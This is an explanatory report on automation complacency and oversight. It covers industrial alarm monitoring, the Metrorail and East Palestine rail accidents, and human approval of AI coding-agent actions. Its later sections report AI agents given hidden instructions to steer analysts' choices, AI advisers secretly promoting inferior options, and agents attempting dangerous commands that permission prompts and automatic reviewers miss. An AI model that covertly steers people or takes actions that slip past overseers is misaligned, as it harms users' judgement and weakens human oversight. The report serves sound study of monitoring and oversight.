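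| Silent pump | Saving if a fault is found | Value of one look | Longest worthwhile look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, has a spare | 1,000 | 0.20 | 12 seconds |
| Loose threshold, ordinary | 20,000 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Tight threshold, ordinary | 20,000 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| Loose threshold, can stop production | 200,000 | 40 | 40 minutes |

These times are upper limits because they assume that the analyst recognises every fault. The model has already missed these faults in the same sensor data, so the analyst may well miss them too. If the analyst finds only half of them in each look, the times halve.

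How often an analyst should check each pump depends on how long a fault is visible before the pump breaks down. Suppose it is 30 days. Checking every 60 days gives the analyst a chance to catch half of the faults the model misses, and checking every 30 days gives a chance to catch them all. Checking every 15 days takes twice as much work as checking every 30 and mostly finds the same faults sooner.

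Checking every silent pump once a month would mean about 165 checks a day. At four minutes each, they would take 11 hours a day and cost as much as they saved, even if the analysts recognised every fault. But if 100 of the pumps can stop production when they fail, checking each of those for ten minutes a month takes only about half an hour a day, and pays for itself even if the analysts recognise only half of the faults. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, an analyst who has time to check the 100 critical pumps and never does is therefore complacent, but one who ignores only the ordinary silent pumps is not.

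Researchers have applied the same standard to people in simulators. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how efficient different patterns of looking would be in a flight task like Parasuraman's. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bahner and colleagues also compared how much people checked with how much they needed to check, and found that they often checked too little. So the objection holds against some claims of complacency but not all.

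The pump calculation also has a weak point, because it assumes the company knows how many faults the model misses. If a software update stops the model from detecting one kind of seal leak, the old miss rate no longer applies. Analysts who have rationally stopped checking pumps without alarms will learn of these leaks only when the pumps break down.

### Rare faults and lost skill

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up on each picture sooner.

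The effect also occurs among professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added breast scans to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same scans in a session where half the cases had cancer.

Missed faults among the silent pumps are about 50 times rarer than the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment. An analyst who checks ten silent pumps a day would see a missed fault roughly every two years. The company therefore shouldn't assume that these checks will find as many faults as the same analyst finds among the alarms. Giving up early is partly sensible, since nearly all of the pumps are healthy, but because of it, analysts told to "look over the silent pumps" may sign many checklists while finding few faults.

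Lisanne Bainbridge raised a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators may have lost the skill through lack of practice. They also know less about the current state of the process than someone who has been running it by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also doubted that people could keep watch in the meantime. *Attention-Boosting Protocols* notes that Bainbridge's paper cites research putting the limit for this kind of visual monitoring at about half an hour.

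Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

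Pump analysts could lose their skill in a similar way. Someone who learned the job by reading vibration trends every day can often tell a worn bearing from a loose cable. A new analyst who has only confirmed the model's alarms may never learn to recognise faults the model misses, and will be least able to help when an update disables the model.

### Fifty analysts and an agent that took sides

The flight and plant experiments used simple aids that either sounded an alarm or gave short advice. An AI agent also does much of the task itself and can argue for its choices. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of how much such an agent sways professionals. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts about an hour's worth of data analysis to do with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. All had experience in causal inference, the statistics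 of working out what caused what. They had to estimate whether an advice service for farms raised productivity, then recommend whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the task's four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and the final recommendation. For example, the analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could weight every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

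On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favored, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it (86%) than when it favored the other one (14%). If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's option by chance.

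The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the analytical choices can lead to a recommendation on their own. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's assigned sides predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who read only the explanations could not have told which decisions the analysts had thought through for themselves.

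Both options were defensible, so the trial measured deference, not error. An analyst with no strong view did nothing wrong by accepting a reasonable suggestion. Deferring may even have been sensible, since the agent was good at the technical work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

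KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article, describes other limits. The agent had explicit instructions to take a side, and the study used only one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

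An agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports a comparison in which an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This hardly matters for one analyst, but if hundreds use the same agent, they may all make the same debatable choice and take their agreement as confirmation, much as a model's mistakes can repeat across the thousands of pumps that share it.

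Other studies do measure errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegating caused the errors.

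A larger experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly varied the AI's instructions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated the options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers made the odds of people preferring that option five to eight times as high, and most people still called them helpful. The participants weren't professionals, but following these advisers' recommendations was clearly a mistake.

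People sometimes trust AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports an experiment with an AI that outperformed two thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overrode predictions that the AI was confident about. They may have differed from the trial's analysts partly because a radiologist has a trained opinion about the scan before reading the prediction. The analysts often had no opinion yet, because the agent stated its side before they had taken one in 77% of decisions.

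### Comparing three remedies

Randomly inspecting machines the model has not flagged is the only remedy that directly measures what the model misses. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* recommends that people regularly review a sample of the cases a monitoring system has cleared, as if the system had not assessed them. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, and it suits systems that miss faults fairly often. In the pump fleet, faults are too rare for it to work quickly. Even if the model failed completely, ten random inspections a day would find a fault only about every 50 days.

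The company can learn faster from its breakdowns. Each time a pump fails, someone should check whether the model raised an alarm beforehand. This reveals a miss only after the damage is done, but it takes almost no effort and covers the whole fleet. The company can then save most of its inspections for critical pumps, pumps just below the threshold and any group that has just had an update.

Asking analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's output mainly guards against errors of commission. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. With these methods as a group, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were only shown an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least.

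Recording analysts' judgements before they see the model's won't necessarily stop them from deferring to it. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But the record lets the company see how often analysts switch and compare those switches with what crews find at the pumps. The analysts are learning from the model if most switches turn out to be right, but simply following it if they switch just as readily when it is wrong. The radiologists' case suggests that people who commit to an opinion first may also cling to it when the model is better.

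Recording a judgement on all 59 alarms, at two minutes each, would add about two hours of work a day. It also wouldn't help analysts find faults in the silent pumps if they know that every pump on their screen has an alarm. The company could instead hold a weekly session in which an analyst reviews data from the pumps with the day's 12 strongest alarms and from 12 silent pumps, without seeing the model's scores. About seven of the 24 pumps would be faulty, so the analyst would practise finding faults when they are common enough for people to search well, and would have to judge each pump from its data alone.

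Rotation can mean moving people between tasks or handing a task back from the machine to the person. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the engine task to participants for ten minutes midway through a flight simulation. Afterwards, these participants noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) treats this as a benchmark finding that any theory of complacency has to explain.

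Handing work back is the only one of the three remedies aimed directly at Bainbridge's problem of lost skill. Pump analysts could diagnose some faults without the model each month, or join a site crew for a day and see what a worn bearing looks like. Moving analysts between groups of pumps is riskier. It brings a new perspective to each pump, but Britain's rail technicians relied on their knowledge of a location's history to recognise false alarms, and an analyst who changes pumps every week can't build that knowledge.

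### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. They must also be able to interpret that output correctly, decide not to use it and stop the system.

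These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now August 2028.

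Many fleet models will probably fall outside Article 14. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a model that protects a water company's pumps could count as high-risk, while one that schedules maintenance in a paper mill probably would not.

Where Article 14 does apply, a provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a training module and an on-screen warning. Judging by Skitka and colleagues' experiment, that could reduce errors of commission but would do little about errors of omission. An analyst can be aware of automation bias and still have no reason to open one silent pump among 4,941. A provider could do more by having the software show a daily list of silent pumps due for review and record what the analyst finds.

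## Testing whether alarms are still being acted on

An analyst can log a review of a silent pump without having looked for a fault, and alarm records have the same weakness. A monitoring centre can have working sensors, complete logs and somebody on duty, and still leave true alarms unanswered. Investigations of two US railway accidents show how this happens and what the operators could have measured beforehand.

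### Metrorail's 8,000 alarms a week

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C. ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traces the crash to a faulty track circuit.

A track circuit sends an electrical signal through a stretch of rail. A train's wheels divert the signal, and the control system registers the stretch as occupied when the signal doesn't arrive. At Fort Totten, a stray signal inside the equipment resembled the one from the rails, so the system registered the track as empty while a train was standing on it. It then sent the next train a command to proceed at up to 55 mph.

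Control room software compared each circuit with its neighbours and raised two types of alarm. About 5,000 times a week, it raised a "failed-occupied" alarm, which meant that a circuit reported a train where there seemed to be none. About 3,000 times a week, it raised a "failed-vacant" alarm, which meant that a circuit reported empty track where there seemed to be a train. Together they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms of both types. A circuit that flickered between the two states with no train nearby could set off a series of alarms.

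A false report of a train usually just causes delays, but a false report of empty track can remove the protection against a collision. Metrorail classed both as minor alarms. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The track circuit's symbol on the controllers' screens also went back to normal whenever the circuit seemed to be working.

The faulty circuit began to miss almost every train on 17 June, after a crew replaced one of its parts, so its alarms came and went for five days before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the number of alarms across the network "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, who could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming. It was also unclear what Metrorail wanted controllers to do about such an alarm, and the screens updated too slowly to warn of an imminent collision. The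 alarms would have been most useful earlier in those five days, when they could have prompted somebody to repair the circuit or close the track.

The maintenance records gave little sign of danger either. The crew that replaced the part reported the flickering, and the maintenance desk opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. The work order had no incident ticket, so it was not on the list of tickets that managers reviewed. Soon afterwards, other technicians doing a routine test simulated a train at one end of the circuit. The circuit detected it, so they considered the circuit safe even though they had seen it flicker. When investigators repeated the test after the crash, the circuit detected a simulated train at that end but not in the middle.

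Metrorail's engineers had known about this weakness in the test since 2005, when a similar fault nearly caused two collisions elsewhere on the network. They issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle of each circuit, but none of the technicians interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about it. The engineers also wrote software to search past data for circuits that had lost track of a train, and recommended running it once a month. Some managers said they ran it monthly or weekly, but nobody could produce records.

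Even a monthly check would probably have been too infrequent. If scheduled at random, it would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the crash, compared with about 70% for a weekly check. After the crash, Metrorail began running the software twice a day.

### One analyst for a whole railway

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, and some leaked chemicals that caught fire. The evacuation affected about 2,100 residents. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published its investigation in 2024.

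Detectors beside the track use infrared sensors to measure the temperature of each bearing as a train passes. A healthy bearing is usually 20–25°F warmer than the surrounding air. The bearing that failed was between 21°F and 44°F warmer at nine detectors in a row, and then heated up quickly. The table starts with the ninth of those readings.

| Time | Detector | Bearing temperature above the air | Alarm |
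|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | None |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical, sent only to the analyst |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical, sent to the analyst and the crew |

The crew heard the critical alarm about a minute before the derailment, when the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. A non-critical alarm at Salem had gone 39 minutes earlier to one analyst, who was working from home on a 12-hour shift and monitoring alarms from the entire railway. Three other trains had critical alarms at the time, and the analyst didn't notice the one from Salem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), the analyst had no formal lunch or toilet breaks.

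The Los Angeles Times also reports that a single high reading would have led to no action under the railway's rules. According to FRA, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and e-mail the network operations centre, but the rules set no deadline and didn't require anyone to inspect the train. They also didn't specify what the operations centre should do with the e-mail, or who should step in if the analyst didn't respond. The train could therefore have carried on to East Palestine even if the analyst had followed every rule.

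### Sensor, threshold, rule and workload

It is easy to blame both accidents on people who missed an alarm, but several other things had already gone wrong.

| | Metrorail, 2009 | East Palestine, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reported an occupied track as empty | Worked as designed, but gave a modest reading for a bearing that was visibly on fire |
| Threshold | Software classed the alarm as minor | 103°F was well below the 200°F needed to alert the crew |
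| Rule | No clear response to the alarm | No deadline and no inspection |
| Workload | About 8,000 track circuit alarms a week | One analyst with three critical alarms on other trains |

A security camera filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed through Salem. The detector there passed its calibration tests, so it was apparently measuring the surface temperature correctly, but that temperature was a poor guide to how close the bearing was to failure. The reading was below the 170°F threshold for the ordinary warm-bearing alarm. The analyst received an alarm only because the software also checked for sudden rises in temperature.

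A second analyst might have noticed the alarm but would have had no instruction to stop the train, and a rule requiring an inspection would not have helped if the only analyst still missed the alarm. Norfolk Southern needed to change both the staffing and the rule, or send the alarm directly to the crew with an instruction to stop. Alerting the crew directly would have bypassed the overloaded analyst, but it would also have stopped trains for harmless temperature rises. The Los Angeles Times reports that Norfolk Southern has since put two people on duty, a change that addresses only the workload.

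Sensors can also fail in ways that no analyst could notice. When the NTSB investigated another Norfolk Southern derailment, at New Castle, Pennsylvania, it found a miswired detector and problems in the procedures at the same monitoring desk. A full test therefore has to start at the sensor and continue until somebody acts on the machine.

### Measuring what happens to each alarm

The share of alarms that people acknowledge shows very little about whether they act on them, though many companies track it. At Metrorail, the software automatically acknowledged any minor alarm that controllers had left alone for a minute, so the rate for those alarms would have been 100% even if no controllers had been present. When an analyst does acknowledge an alarm, the record is the same whether they studied the vibration trend or just clicked to clear the screen.

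The time until somebody first opens the machine's data is more useful, as long as the figure accounts for alarms that nobody opened. If the pump analysts open 40 of the day's 59 alarms after an average of 20 minutes and never open the other 19, the average leaves out almost a third of the alarms. The company should instead report the share of alarms opened within a time limit based on how fast the fault develops. At East Palestine, anything over 39 minutes was too late, while a day is soon enough for most worn pump bearings. The company should also report results for non-critical alarms and busy hours separately, since an overall figure could hide a failure like the one at Salem.

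The company should also record what share of alarms analysts close without looking at the data or sending anyone to the pump. A high share wouldn't prove neglect, since nurses and air traffic controllers often had good reasons not to respond, and a pump analyst may know that a crew is already working on the machine. Recording a short reason for each closure and comparing analysts who handle similar pumps would help distinguish neglect from justified closures.

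Closing many alarms at once is also sometimes justified. An analyst who has traced 300 alarms to a sensor update can save days of work by closing them together, provided somebody has checked for real faults among them. But if an analyst closes 40 unrelated alarms in the last minute of a shift, some of them are probably true. The software can list every batch of more than ten closures in a minute, and a supervisor can ask what the alarms had in common and reopen a few.

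Tests should count muted machines separately, because they produce no alarms for anyone to ignore. The count should include anything the software hides automatically. Metrorail's software, for example, removed a train from the controllers' screens without an alarm if all signs of it disappeared for 30 seconds. This was meant to clear nonexistent trains, which faulty circuits made appear more than 1,000 times a week.

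The best measure is what later happens to the machines whose alarms analysts dismissed. Suppose analysts forward 14 of the 59 alarms, including eight of the nine true ones, and dismiss the other 45, one of which is true. If a crew inspected a random 50 dismissed alarms over a month, it would find about one fault. If the analysts chose at random, it would find seven or eight. Four or more faults would be a strong warning, because careful analysts would have a result that bad only about once in 40 months. The inspections would cost about 25,000, most of which the crew would usually recover by finding one fault.

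A closed repair order doesn't prove that the problem is gone either. In February 2008, the Metrorail maintenance desk opened an earlier order because the Fort Totten circuit was flickering. Somebody closed the order in September without recording what anyone had done, and the flickering continued. The pump company should check whether the alarm returns after each repair and, if it does, treat the repair as failed until somebody finds another explanation.

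### Planting test alarms

Even with these measures, the company may wait a long time for enough true alarms to judge its analysts. It can judge them sooner by planting test alarms, which look real but have a known correct response.

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then displays a message showing that the image was a test and whether the screener caught it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that these results measure a screener fairly only with enough data and a large, varied set of images. Some weapons are much harder to see than others, so a screener who happens to get the easy ones will look better than a colleague who doesn't.

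Projected images test only the person at the screen. Undercover tests, in which somebody carries a mock weapon through the checkpoint, also test whether the scanner shows the item and whether staff find it in a search. In 2015, ABC News reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that investigators got banned items past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 such tests.

The pump company has a similar choice. It can add a ready-made alarm to the analysts' list, which tests only the analysts. It can feed a recording of a real bearing fault into the data from a healthy pump, which also tests the model and the threshold. Or it can create the signal at the machine, for example by attaching a small vibrating device next to a sensor. This last kind of test takes the most work, but it is the only one that would find a miswired sensor.

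A planted alarm also has to resemble the failures people are likely to miss. A faulty circuit passed Metrorail's routine test because the test simulated a train only at the end where detection still worked. If the pump company planted only obvious bearing faults on quiet mornings, its analysts could catch them all and still miss a leaking seal on a busy night. To reproduce the situation at East Palestine, the company would plant a non-critical alarm while an analyst was dealing with several urgent ones.

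### How many planted alarms are enough

Suppose the analysts catch all 20 of the alarms the company has planted. Their true miss rate could still be about 14%, because a team that missed 14% of alarms would have a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if analysts catch all n planted alarms, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 20, this is close to 3 / n. The next table shows how many planted alarms the company needs to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below a given level.

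| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the company plants one alarm per working day, it would need about three months to show that its team misses fewer than 5% of them, and well over a year to show that the team misses fewer than 1%. The calculation assumes that each test is independent and typical of real faults, so planting the same bearing alarm 59 times would mostly show that analysts recognise that alarm.

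The company needs far fewer tests to detect a large drop in attention, just as the airport investigators could have found the serious problem at the checkpoints with fewer than 70. Suppose analysts normally miss 5% of true alarms but have started to miss 40%. If the company investigates whenever they miss at least four out of 20 planted alarms, it has a 98% chance of noticing the change and less than a 2% chance of investigating when the miss rate is still 5%.

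The team's results are weak evidence about any one analyst. If four analysts share the 20 planted alarms equally, each gets five, and one who catches all five could still be missing 45% of true alarms. At one test a week per analyst, the company would need more than a year to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more for any one of them. It should therefore judge the team as a whole and use individual results mainly to decide whom to help.

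### What planted alarms cost

Checking 20 planted alarms a month takes just under seven hours at 20 minutes each. If the analysts have time to spare, those hours cost about 400 at the earlier rate of 60 an hour. If they already have more alarms than they can check, each planted alarm displaces a real one. At the loose threshold, an alarm is worth about 2,600 on average (155,000 / 59), so 20 planted alarms would cost over 50,000. The loss is much smaller if analysts work from the highest score down, because the alarms they don't reach are the least likely to be true. The company still needs some tests during busy periods, since that is when analysts are most likely to miss an alarm.

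A more serious risk is that an analyst dismisses a real alarm as a test. If a fleet has nine true alarms a day and one planted alarm, only about a tenth of the convincing alarms are tests. But in a fleet with one real fault a month, a daily test would make up about 95% of the convincing alarms, and analysts could reasonably assume that the next one was a test. Such a fleet should use fewer planted alarms and accept that reliable results will take longer. In any fleet, analysts should know that tests occur and treat every alarm as real until the software identifies it as a test.

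The software should reveal that an alarm was planted as soon as the analyst has made a decision, so that no crew travels to a healthy pump. To test the crew's response as well, the company can arrange for the site manager to call off the job before anyone leaves. The company also has to keep planted alarms out of the data it uses to retrain the model, or the model will learn from faults that never existed.

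Tests can also change the behaviour they measure. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. Planted alarms may therefore keep analysts alert, but the analysts' catch rate could fall if the tests stopped.

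### Who should see the results

Analysts should see their own test results straight away, while they still remember why they dismissed an alarm. The people who set thresholds, rules and staffing also need the results, because analysts can't fix most of the problems the tests reveal. If analysts miss planted alarms only when the list is long, the company needs more analysts or fewer alarms. If they open the alarms and wrongly dismiss them, they may need better data or training. If they pass the alarms on and nobody prepares a visit, the problem is at the site or in the rules.

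Punishing individuals based on test results would probably make the results less accurate, because analysts would have a reason to warn one another about tests. The NTSB criticised Metrorail for placing much of the responsibility for preventing accidents on frontline staff, and drew on research linking safety to people being able to report problems without fear of blame.

Someone outside the monitoring centre should run at least some of the tests, because the centre's managers have an interest in good results. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that some airports had not submitted complete results from tests that used projected threat images. It also reported that an independent contractor's tests suggested the airport security agency's own undercover tests overstated screeners' performance.

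The results should also reach the company's directors. Three days after the Fort Totten crash, Metrorail's board received a safety presentation with figures for escalator and car park injuries but nothing on progress in fixing the problems safety auditors had found. The NTSB concluded that the board had not asked for enough information about those problems. The pump company's directors could receive three figures each quarter: planted alarms missed, faults found among dismissed alarms, and breakdowns where the model had raised an alarm and nobody acted.

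Outside scrutiny doesn't guarantee that a company will provide enough staff. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent oversight body, audited the same control centre years after the crash. It described the controllers as overworked and undertrained (WMSC, 2020), and later found that there were still too few of them and that turnover was rising (WMSC, 2025). Whoever controls the monitoring centre's budget should therefore have to respond in writing when the tests show that analysts are missing alarms for lack of time.

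## What happens when people approve AI agents' actions

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve a single action by an AI agent before it runs. Claude Code, the coding agent from Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts, used these prompts by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer can approve the action, reject it, or approve it and turn off prompts for similar actions.

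### Why a prompt resembles a poor alarm

Like a pump alarm, a permission prompt is meant to get a person's attention, but it appears because of the type of action, not because of any sign of danger. Harmful and harmless commands of that type both trigger it. In the formula for predictive value, h and f are therefore both 100%, so the predictive value equals the base rate, which is the share of these actions that are dangerous.

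Few approval prompts from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, concern a dangerous action. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 720 reach outside the sandbox and 7 are rejected by an automatic reviewer. If all 7 were dangerous and the reviewer missed few others, about 1% of prompts would concern a dangerous action, compared with 15% of alarms at the loose pump threshold. The true share is probably lower, because the reviewer also rejected 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved.

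Reading every prompt could still be worthwhile. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a prompt carefully takes 15 seconds, and a developer's time costs 60 an hour. Each reading costs 0.25, or 250 per dangerous prompt, so it pays if the developer would recognise the danger and the dangerous action would cost more than 250. Wiping a customer database would cost far more. But a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would spend 50 minutes a day reading them and see a dangerous one about once a week.

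A prompt also puts more pressure on people than a pump alarm does, because ignoring it stops the agent's work, whereas a pump keeps running when its alarm is ignored. Approving is the quickest way to clear the prompt, but it is also the response that lets harmful actions through. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that constant approvals cancel out the time the agent saves: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

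### What users approve and what they skip

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who rejected all the dangerous actions and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Someone who matched probabilities, rejecting about the share of actions they expected to be dangerous, would also approve nearly everything. Users reject 3%, presumably often because the agent was doing something useless or unwanted.

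Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that are practically as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had turned the prompts off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

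*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by planting some, much as the pump company could plant test alarms. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study team replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The team changed only the text, so the dangerous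 command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model judges actions in place of the user. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had stopped.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
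|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 90%. Adding a person to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They stopped only 6, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. People were least useful where the automatic check needed help, perhaps because those commands showed fewer signs of danger. A more careful reviewer who stopped 60% of the 116 would raise the combined total to about 96%. But people who knew that an automatic check was running might look less carefully than these testers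 did.

The testers also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like alarm fatigue, and a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would pass 50 before lunch. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The late group includes only testers who reached 50 prompts, and some of them may have been approving prompts quickly from the start.

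### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer working with their own files. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them care more.

Clearly dangerous commands were probably also easier for auto mode to catch than the dangerous actions that come up in real use. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at the company. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had rejected them, so real users do catch some dangerous actions.

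Developers' own accounts suggest that inattention also occurs outside the test environment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who hadn't. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior.

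In an independent experiment where actions that deserved rejection were common, people caught a much larger share of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. With only 18 prompts to answer, 39% of which deserved rejection, they had good reason to read each one.

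In another group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This raised the predictive value of a prompt from 39% to 70%, but participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw all eighteen. The prompts used the same wording for each action in both groups. More accurate prompts may help only if people know they are more accurate.

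A third group wrote its own rules in advance and did worse. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

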